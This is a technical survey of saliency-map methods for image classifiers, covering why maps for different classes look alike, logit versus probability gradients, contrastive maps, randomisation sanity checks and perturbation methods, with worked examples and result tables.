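A saliency map can be free of noise and still fail to distinguish one class from another. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two look essentially the same. Rudin objects to publishing only the map for the correct label, because a method could produce the same map for every class, even for a classifier that is always wrong, and readers would not know.

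### What two maps have in common

The classes in a CNN share every layer except the last. If $h(x)$ is the list of features that reaches the last layer and $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$, its logit is $w_c^{T}h(x)$ plus a constant. By the chain rule, the logit's gradient with respect to the input is $J^{T}w_c$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. $J$ is the same for all classes, so classes with similar weights have similar gradients.

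*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. When a network's last layer takes averaged feature maps as input, Grad-CAM's weights for a class are proportional to the classifier's weights for that class. The weights for these two species are so similar that Grad-CAM produces nearly identical maps for both on a photograph of a grosbeak. Both maps correctly highlight the blue body, because it raises both logits.

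Some of the resemblance comes from how the maps are drawn. Gradient times input multiplies every class's gradient by the same pixels, so the outlines of the photograph appear in all the maps. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) shows such maps for a handwritten 3, and the 3 is clearly visible in the map for every digit. The maps differ in their signs. The map for "7" gives positive scores to pixels that belong in a 7 and negative scores to pixels that don't. The classic input gradient map discards the signs by showing absolute values, so a pixel with a derivative of +5 for "husky" and −5 for "flute" is equally bright in both maps.

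Guided backpropagation has a further problem, which the next section covers: its altered backward pass tends towards the same map for every class.

### Logit gradients and probability gradients

Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by probability. Since $\nabla p_i = p_i\,\nabla\log p_i$,

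$$\nabla p_i = p_i\Big(\nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Big)$$

The bracket compares class $i$ with the average class. A pixel that raises every logit by the same amount scores zero, as it should, because it changes no probability. The logit gradient $\nabla z_i$ doesn't include this comparison. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that the same pixel can therefore have any score in a logit map.

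The drawback of the probability gradient appears when class $i$'s own term is taken out of the sum:

$$\nabla p_i = p_i(1-p_i)\Big(\nabla z_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{p_j}{1-p_i}\,\nabla z_j\Big)$$

The factor in front is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5, about 0.01 when it is 0.99, and about 0.0001 when it is 0.9999. The probability's gradient therefore approaches zero as the network becomes more certain, whereas the logit gradient doesn't.

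The factor is the same for every pixel in a single map, so it disappears when software rescales the colours to the map's brightest point. It matters when a method averages gradients over several images, because the images on which the network is undecided then dominate the average. It also matters when anything else disturbs the tiny gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn that random effects of training can easily swamp the gradient of the loss on confident predictions. Lerma and Lucas also tried the gradient of $\log p_i$ and could barely see a difference in Grad-CAM maps, because the two gradients differ only by the constant factor $p_i$.

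Researchers disagree about which score to use. Lerma and Lucas favour logits for methods with vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that follow a path from a baseline, such as integrated gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead reports that the Grad-CAM family does better on probabilities and path methods do better on logits. Many users don't choose deliberately. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, note that classifiers in PyTorch, a standard library, usually stop at the logits, so people often run integrated gradients on those. Two heatmaps labelled with the same method may therefore explain different quantities.

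Computing the maps from class probabilities also doesn't help if the maps drop the gradients' signs. With two classes, $p_2 = 1 - p_1$, so the two gradients are opposites and their absolute values are identical.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret have a more basic objection to logit gradients, which is that the network's predictions don't determine them. Take a classifier with three inputs, two classes and the logits $(3x_1,\; x_2)$. The third input has no effect on anything. Now add $10x_3$ to both logits. The softmax cancels the addition:

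$$p_1 = \frac{e^{3x_1+10x_3}}{e^{3x_1+10x_3}+e^{x_2+10x_3}} = \frac{e^{3x_1}}{e^{3x_1}+e^{x_2}}$$

The two classifiers give the same probabilities for every possible input. At the input (1, 1, 1) their gradients are:

| | Original classifier | With 10x₃ added to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Logit gradient, class 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 10) |
| Logit gradient, class 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 10) |
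| Probability gradient, class 1 | (0.315, −0.105, 0) | (0.315, −0.105, 0) |

In the original classifier, the logit maps for the two classes have nothing in common. After the addition, they have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and the brightest input in both has no influence on any prediction. Any other function of the image would cancel in the same way, so someone could make the logit gradients show almost any picture without changing any predictions. Occlusion has the same weakness if it records logits, since removing $x_3$ lowers both by 10. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording probabilities or accuracy in tests that delete pixels.

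In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, a real CNN. They added up the activations in the upper left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to all the logits. The network's output probabilities stayed the same. Grad-CAM maps computed from logits now highlighted the upper left corner, whether the map was for a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while maps computed from probabilities didn't change.

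Lerma and Lucas suggest that such a shift could also arise by accident, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, but they give no example. There is some reason to doubt that a large shift would arise this way in the last layer. The derivative of the usual training loss with respect to each logit is $p_c - t_c$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and these derivatives sum to zero across the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the classes' weight vectors. Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks all weights, also shrinks any component the vectors shared at the start. So the VGG19 experiment proves that logit maps can be badly misleading, but its result probably doesn't apply to a typical network.

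Srinivas and Fleuret proposed an explanation for why logit gradients usually look sensible even though nothing forces them to. They hypothesized that a logit also measures how typical the image is of its class, so its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical. To test this, they trained 18-layer residual networks on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, with extra penalties that made the logits better or worse measures of typicality. The networks whose logits measured it better had clearer gradients, which also identified irrelevant pixels more accurately. The network whose logits measured it worse had the noisiest gradients. If the hypothesis is right, a logit map for "husky" partly shows what makes the picture a typical husky photograph, and much of that would be typical of other dog photographs too.

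### Noise in the difference between two maps

Subtracting one map from the other can remove what they share. This works exactly for logit gradients, because the gradient of $z_1 - z_2$ is the difference of the two gradients, so any function added to both logits cancels. In the example above, the difference is (3, −1, 0) whether or not the shared function is added.

Noise makes the subtraction less reliable. Suppose a pixel has a shared score of 1.0 in both maps, plus a class-specific score of +0.1 in the first and −0.1 in the second, and each map has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the first map alone, the score of 1.1 is more than five times the noise. Subtracting the maps cancels the 1.0 and leaves a difference of 0.2. The noise doesn't cancel, because independent errors add up in their squares:

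$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$$

The noise is now larger than the signal. If the noise is normally distributed, the difference has the wrong sign 24% of the time, so the pixel would appear to be evidence for the wrong class even though both original maps would still look clean.

Subtracting one map from the other cancels the noise they share, along with the shared score. If the errors in the two maps have a correlation of 0.9, the noise in the difference falls to 0.09 and the wrong sign appears only about 1% of the time. Real maps share some of their noise because both backward passes go through the same active ReLUs and the same max-pooling positions. Users can make the maps share more of it by using the same noisy copies for both classes in SmoothGrad, or the same masks in RISE.

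### Letting classes compete for pixels

To remedy this, Gupta and Arora compute gradient times input for every label and compare the scores at each pixel. The map for the chosen label keeps a positive score only if no other label gives that pixel a higher one, and a negative score only if no other label gives it a lower one. All other scores are set to zero. They justify comparing scores across labels by completeness, which means that the scores in each map add up to that label's logit and are therefore in the same unit. This holds exactly in ReLU networks without bias terms. It doesn't hold exactly in networks with bias terms, but in VGG-19 the sum of the scores rose roughly in line with the logit.

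Researchers tested the competitive method by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. They judged by eye that the competitive maps went almost blank as soon as any layer was random, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph. The blank maps are weaker evidence than they seem, because if all labels are equally likely to win a pixel, each label's map in a network with 1,000 classes keeps about one pixel in 1,000. This would happen whether or not the surviving scores are right in a trained network.

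Competition has two other weaknesses. When a pixel scores 1.1 for one class and 0.9 for the other, the first class keeps the full 1.1, although only 0.2 of it separates the classes. With the noise from the example above, the pixel goes to the wrong class 24% of the time. The method's result can also change when the same term is added to every logit. Subtracting $10x_1$ from both logits of the three-input classifier gives $x_1$ a score of −7 for class 1 and −10 for class 2. The method then removes $x_1$ from the map for class 1, because −7 is negative but not the lowest score, even though $x_1$ is the only input that favours class 1.

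### Asking why one class rather than another

Contrastive maps explain what in an image favors one class over another. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) presented an early version based on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. For a photograph containing a zebra and an elephant, layer-wise relevance propagation alone gave the same map for both classes, highlighting both animals. The contrastive version highlighted only the animal whose class was being explained.

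Wang and Wang start with the map for one class and subtract the maps of all the other classes, each weighted by its share of the remaining probability. The result is the large bracket in the second formula for $\nabla p_i$, so for gradients and Grad-CAM their method amounts to starting the backward pass from the probability. For one photograph of a black-footed albatross, a network gave the correct class a probability of 0.221 and the northern fulmar 0.731. The researchers blurred the pixels that counted against "albatross", which should have raised its probability. It fell below 0.05 when they chose the pixels using Grad-CAM on logits, but rose to 0.835 when they used the contrastive map.

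*Why Not Other Classes?* repeated this kind of test on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, using images where the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) reran the test with separate code. The table shows a class's share of the top two classes' combined probability after blurring everything except the pixels in its favour. A higher share is better.

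| Class | Before blurring | Grad-CAM on logits | Contrastive Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable, original study | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 |
| Second, original study | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Most probable, rerun | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second, rerun | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the numerical results well, but they couldn't reproduce the look of the published heatmaps, and their maps had much larger negative areas. The test suits the method because the score depends only on the difference between two logits, and the contrastive map differentiates nearly the same quantity. The contrastive maps for the top two classes were almost complementary. This has to happen when two classes share nearly all the probability, and the second map then adds little to the first.

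Subtracting the plain average of the other 199 classes' maps hardly changed the Grad-CAM map. Wang and Wang partly attribute this to dividing by 199, but if all 199 maps were similar, their average would be as strong as any one of them, and subtracting it would leave almost nothing. The resemblance must therefore be mostly between the maps of a few closely competing classes, at least when the maps keep their signs.

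Finer-CAM uses only those competitors. Zhang and colleagues compute Grad-CAM from the target's logit minus 0.6 times the logit of a similar class, and average the weights over the three most similar classes. For the grosbeak, the highlighted area moves from the body to the wings. They also tried subtracting finished Grad-CAM maps, but the results were noisy because the final ReLU had already set the negative totals to zero. In one test, they hid the top 5% of pixels and recorded how much more the target's probability fell than its closest rival's. On a dataset of 525 bird species, Finer-CAM raised this difference modestly, from 0.174 to 0.192, and barely changed the ordinary deletion score. Subtracting only 0.6 of the similar class's logit also leaves part of any common shift in place. In the three-input classifier, the gradient becomes (3, −0.6, 4), and the irrelevant $x_3$ still ranks first.

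Perturbation methods can also produce contrastive maps. In *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that users felt more confident with these maps than with standard saliency maps, but that doesn't show that the users understood the classifier better.

### How well Grad-CAM separates classes

Selvaraju and colleagues present Grad-CAM as highly class-discriminative. In their main example, a photo of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat and the map for "boxer" covers only the dog. The guided backpropagation maps for the two classes are nearly identical.

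They also ran a study with 43 online workers. For photographs containing exactly two labelled kinds of object, they drew a map for one kind and asked the workers which of the two it depicted. The study used 90 image-category pairs, and each map received nine ratings. Workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. For deconvolution, an older method that also alters the backward pass at ReLUs, multiplying by the Grad-CAM map raised accuracy from 53.33% to 61.23%.

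Grad-CAM clearly helped, but even with the best maps people were wrong in almost four cases out of ten, compared with five out of ten for guessing between two categories. The study tested Grad-CAM maps only after multiplying them by finer maps, not on their own. It also used pairs of different objects, which usually occupy different parts of a photograph, so a coarse map can separate them by location. Grosbeak and Grandala are candidate labels for the same bird, and Grad-CAM failed to separate them. It seems to distinguish classes mostly when their objects are in different places.

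In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered the cat and dog photograph imperceptibly until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" was about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, which is fair for locating dogs. But because the map is computed from the "boxer" logit, it does not show that the network assigned the class almost no probability, or why "airliner" scored highest.

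### Different questions need different maps

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that much of the confusion comes from not stating which question a map should answer. They sort questions by whether they involve an alternative ("Why husky?" or "Why husky and not shih-tzu?") and by whether they concern a single class or a group ("Why husky?" or "Why dog?"). In terms of the formulas above, the choices look roughly like this:

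| Question | Score to explain | Affected by a shift common to all logits? |
|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | husky logit | yes |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | husky logit minus shih-tzu logit | no |
| Why husky and not anything else? | husky probability | no |
| Why dog? | total probability of the dog breeds | no |

Similar maps are a fault only when someone wants to know why the network chose one class over another. The blue body is a good answer to what supports "grosbeak" and equally to what supports "Grandala", but explaining the choice between them requires the wings.

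Elisha and colleagues also propose four measures, each of which hides the highlighted pixels and tracks the probabilities of the relevant classes or groups. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM scored 22.6 and integrated gradients 13.5 on the measure for one class against another, after both were adapted to the contrastive question. The best method, which three of the same researchers had helped develop, scored 25.1. The four measures use different formulas with different ranges, so the higher scores for questions about groups than for questions about single classes don't support the researchers' conclusion that groups are easier to explain. The class-against-class measure also doesn't subtract the lead that the predicted class had before any pixels were hidden, so part of every method's score reflects the network's initial confidence.

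## Whether a map depends on what the network has learned

If a map explains what a trained network does, it should change when the network's learned weights change. People need to test this because some saliency maps for a photograph of a bird look much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network or training data. Someone who already believes that the network recognised the bird by its outline could take either image as confirmation.

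*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two randomisation tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. One compares a trained network's maps with those from a copy with random weights, and the other compares them with maps from a network trained on random labels.

### Random weights

The weight test used Inception v3, a large CNN trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers computed a map, replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then randomised the next block down as well, and continued in 17 steps until no learned weights remained. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. They also tested smaller networks trained on Fashion MNIST and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

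They measured the similarity between the old and new maps in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order in which two maps rank the pixels, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. The fourth, based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), compares the directions of edges. As a check, they compared the maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average similarities were all within 0.005 of zero, so high values don't arise by chance.

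The input gradient passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues count plain Grad-CAM as passing, but by SSIM its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation did. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often have large blank areas, which may inflate the SSIM.

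For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. However, the bird was still recognisable in the maps after several more blocks were randomised, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high.

The researchers also tested a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its guided-backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of the same network with random weights. A doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

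### Random labels

A network with random weights is an extreme comparison, because it can't classify anything. For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label "7". They trained networks to get more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which is possible only by memorising the images. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared the maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels.

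Input-gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided-backpropagation maps changed visibly but still had positive scores over most of the digit. In the gradient-times-input and integrated-gradients maps, many scores changed sign, but the digit stayed clearly visible. An analyst could easily have mistaken these maps for ones from a network that had learned to read digits.

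### Why outlines appear without training

Multiplying gradients by the input preserves the image's outlines after randomisation, just as it does in the maps for different classes. Suppose a pixel on a white stroke has value 0.9 and gradient 2, and a background pixel has value 0 and gradient 3. The products are 1.8 and 0. If randomising the network changes the gradients to −1.5 and 1, the products become −1.35 and 0. The stroke's sign has flipped, but a map of absolute values shows a bright stroke on a black background both before and after. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients, and the images' structure still dominated the result. Integrated gradients with a black baseline includes the same multiplication. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly showed that integrated gradients passes the weight test if the comparison keeps the signs,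 so much of this failure comes from discarding them.

Outlines can also appear in the gradient itself. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with a single 3 × 3 filter $w$, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Away from the border, nine units have pixel $p$ in their view, and the gradient at $p$ is a sum over them:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{u \,\ni\, p} a_u\, w_{u,p}$$

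Here $a_u$ is 1 if unit $u$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $w_{u,p}$ is the filter weight by which unit $u$ multiplies pixel $p$. The pixel values affect the gradient only by determining which nearby units are active. The gradient is therefore constant across an evenly lit area, where all nine units are in the same state, and changes at an edge, where some of them switch off.

A single row of pixels shows the effect. Suppose each unit adds up −2 times the pixel on its left, its own pixel, and 2 times the pixel on its right. The row goes from bright (5) to dark (1) and continues in both directions.

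| Pixel value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter response | 5 | 5 | 5 | −3 | −7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit active? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 on both the bright and dark sides and differs only around the edge. The network is untrained, and the filter's weights are arbitrary.

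### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

This network is unusual because its output is a sum in which every unit has the same positive weight. In a CNN with many filters, the later layers weight some units positively and others negatively. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that with random weights, this mix of signs turns the ordinary gradient into noise, whereas guided backpropagation approximately recovers the photograph. Their proof covers a network with one convolutional layer, and they extend the argument to deeper networks.

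A filter is active on an image patch only if the sum of its weights times the pixel values is positive. If the filters point in random directions, the average of the active ones points in the same direction as the patch. Guided backpropagation discards all negative signals on the backward pass, so for each patch it adds up the active filters, each multiplied by a positive number, and the sum approaches a multiple of the patch.

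For example, take a patch of two pixels, (3, 1), and the filters (1, 2), (2, −1), (−1, −2) and (−2, 1). Their responses are 5, 5, −5 and −5, so only (1, 2) and (2, −1) are active. Suppose the network has two copies of each filter, one with a returning signal of +1 and one with −1. The ordinary gradient adds each active filter once and subtracts it once, which gives (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the subtractions and gives (1, 2) + (2, −1) = (3, 1), the patch itself. With random signals, the additions and subtractions in the ordinary gradient don't cancel exactly, which leaves noise.

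Putting the recovered patches back in place gives an approximate copy of the image, whichever class the map is meant to explain. The copy is inexact partly because the average of the active filters has the same length for every patch, so faint patterns come out as strong as bold ones.

Small filters make the image easy to recover. For filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that around 1,000 filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random CNN with 64 filters produced a better picture than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, which has to recover the whole image at once.

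In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. The first layer's filters respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Adebayo and colleagues' finding of no change is therefore somewhat too strong for VGG-16, where the random network's map contained every fine detail of the photograph but the trained network's did not. However, when Nie and colleagues kept the trained weights up to the start of the last convolutional block and randomised everything above, the map looked nearly the same as in the fully trained network. Guided backpropagation depends on what the convolutional layers have learned to respond to, and hardly at all on how the fully connected layers use those responses to choose a class.

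*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the theorem to RectGrad and some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. The proof is also for one hidden layer and requires only that the random weights have no preferred direction. RectGrad's maps, too, may therefore get much of their clean appearance from the photograph.

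### Why some backward rules lose the class

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a different problem in the $z^+$-rule, a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The rule passes back only positive contributions, so at each layer it multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices tends towards a matrix of rank one, which turns any vector of scores into a multiple of the same vector.

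Suppose that every layer has two units and divides the scores using

$$Z = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The backward pass starts from (1, 0) for one class and from (0, 1) for another.

| Layers passed | Scores for class 1 | Scores for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

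After five layers the class makes almost no difference. In general, a rank-one matrix has the form $C = c\,\gamma^{T}$, so for any starting vector $v$

$$Cv = (\gamma^{T}v)\,c$$

The starting vector affects only the number in brackets. Software rescales the map before drawing it, so this number can at most flip the colours.

The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutions mix scores only between neighbouring positions, so convergence across the whole image is slower, but Sixt and colleagues still found it in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For one photograph, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. Convergence is probably also why layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted both the zebra and the elephant in the earlier example.

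Of the eight altered backward rules that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT remained sensitive to the later layers. It lets positive and negative scores influence each other at every layer, and when the researchers separated the two, DeepLIFT converged too. Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and RectGrad fail for a different reason. Because of their extra ReLU or threshold, their backward pass isn't a product of fixed matrices. The ordinary gradient, which contains negative numbers, did not converge. Sarpong and Commey now list failure in randomisation tests as the typical weakness of methods that change the backward rule.

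### Whether centred objects confound the test

An MNIST image contains one digit on a blank background. A network trained to read digits can only use the strokes, so a correct map highlights them. A random network also responds to the strokes, because the image contains nothing else. The two networks' maps can therefore look alike even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this confounds the weight test, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers use. ImageNet photographs often show a single centred object too.

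Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which trained and random networks should produce different maps:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to read the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They combined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a particular group of five classes. Its accuracy was about 77%.

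Guided backpropagation passed in all three experiments. With the added shapes, it highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other. With the photographs, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both pictures.

These results disprove the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the network, but they don't show that it can explain why an ordinary classifier chose one class over another. According to Nie and colleagues, the map shows what gets through the convolutional layers, which in these tasks could learn to suppress the irrelevant object. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, those layers have to keep features useful for any of them. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye. They conclude that the test may be too weak for choosing between methods, because guided backpropagation and the input gradient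 both pass it when the task is suitable.

### Why a faithful map may change little

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start from two tests favoring different saliency methods. In one, they replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better on this test than the input gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but those three gradient methods did better on the weight-randomization test.

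One reason is that the similarity measures favour noisy maps. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result.

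Suppose part of a map has variance 1 and doesn't change when the network is randomized. Without noise, the factor is 1 and the method fails. If the map also contains noise with variance 9, and the noise before randomization is unrelated to the noise after it, the covariance is still 1 but each variance is 10, so the factor is about 2/20 = 0.1. The method now appears to pass, although the informative part of its map is the same. Input gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which gives them an advantage on this test.

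The other reason is that a network with random upper layers is still partly trained. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can respond to it either. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark whether or not the upper layers are random.

Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose $n_L$ units with large activations and $n_S$ units with small ones feed into a unit with random weights, and each large activation is at least $K$ times any small one. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's contribution exceeds it is at most

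$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. With 100 small activations for every large one, it rises to 25%. So the regions that activate the trained layers most usually still dominate the output after randomisation, and many maps will highlight them.

Skip connections preserve even more of the earlier signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their old values, because the skip connection carried the earlier signal around the random layer. The map barely changed, which was correct because the output had barely changed either.

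These arguments explain why a good map may keep some of its features while the lower layers are still trained. They explain less well why Adebayo and colleagues found guided backpropagation's maps almost unchanged after randomising every layer. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the network should change the map, but they recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

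Passing the randomisation test is therefore necessary, provided that the randomisation changes what the network does, but it is not sufficient. A program that turned a network's weights into a scrambled pattern would pass, since new weights would produce a new pattern, but its maps would explain nothing. The input gradient also passes, yet on BlockMNIST it highlighted a block whose removal left almost every prediction unchanged.

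### Revised tests and a recent failure

Hedström and colleagues proposed two revisions in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One averages the maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that noise has less influence on the result. The other drops the similarity measure and checks whether maps become more complex once all the weights are random. Guided backpropagation might pass this second version without explaining the choice of class, because its map for Nie and colleagues' random VGG-16 reproduced every detail of the photograph, while its map for the trained network was sparser.

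*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more broadly for statistical testing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some brain regions seemed to respond, because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested. In the same way, an explanation method can produce plausible results for a network that has learned nothing.

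The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to $B$ random networks and calculate a score $T$ for how well each explanation fits. If $T_0$ is the trained network's score, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \ge T_0}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In the paper's experiments, which use language models instead of image classifiers, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from every layer of a trained model. But the test could not distinguish the result at any layer from the results for 100 random networks.

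*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests scoring attributions by their correlation with the effects of actual interventions, and it scores each explanation against the network that produced it. A perfect method would then have a correlation of 1 for the trained network and for every random one, so its p-value would be 1 and it would fail the test. For saliency maps, it makes more sense to score all the maps against the trained network. A map that depends on the learned weights should then predict that network's behaviour better than maps from random networks do. A noisy map would not score better just because it is different each time.

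New methods still fail the original test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) presents SplitLRP, which splits a trained network into two networks that have no negative weights and whose difference equals the original. It then applies layer-wise relevance propagation to the pair. The researchers randomised only the last three layers of VGG-16, which are fully connected, and compared the maps before and after. Lower values mean that a map changed more.

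| Method | Rank correlation | Edge directions (HOG) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.353 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.584 |
| Deconvolution | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.481 |
| SplitLRP, map taken at an early layer | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.471 |
| SplitLRP, map taken at a late layer | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.446 |

Rank correlation and edge directions showed almost no change in SplitLRP's maps, even though the randomized layers were the ones that determine the class. SSIM alone would make SplitLRP look more sensitive to the learned weights than integrated gradients.

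Zimmermann and Loho attribute the failure to gradients that grow very large when no weights are negative. Sixt and colleagues' theorem suggests a simpler explanation. SplitLRP also passes its scores through a chain of non-negative matrices, and such chains converge fastest in fully connected layers. SplitLRP nevertheless located objects well, and in its late-layer version the brightest pixel fell on the labelled object in 87% of test images, compared with 80% for integrated gradients.

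## What hiding parts of an image measures

Perturbation methods change the image, run the unmodified network again and record the output, so every score comes from the network's measured behavior. They test what the output depends on only by comparing the original image with one particular altered copy. The scores therefore also depend on how someone chose to alter the image and divide the effect among the pixels.

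### Four methods as experiments

| Method | What it hides | What replaces the hidden part | What it records | How a region gets its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | one square at a time | a flat colour, often grey | class probability | the drop when the square covers it |
| LIME | random subsets of superpixels | a flat colour, often grey | output for the class | its weight in a fitted linear model |
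| RISE | about half the image at a time | zero, blended in at soft edges | class probability | the average output over masks that keep it |
| Learned mask | the areas that lower the class score most | a blurred copy or a flat colour | class score | how strongly the final mask hides it |

Fong and Vedaldi proposed learned masks in 2017. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use a version with a 14 × 14 grid of weights $m$ between 0 and 1, enlarged to the size of the image. A weight of 1 keeps a cell and a weight of 0 replaces it with the baseline $b$:

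$$x_m = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot b + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a little random noise. Gradient descent then looks for the mask that minimises

$$\lambda_1\sum_i |1-m_i| \;+\; \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(m) \;+\; S_c(x_m)$$

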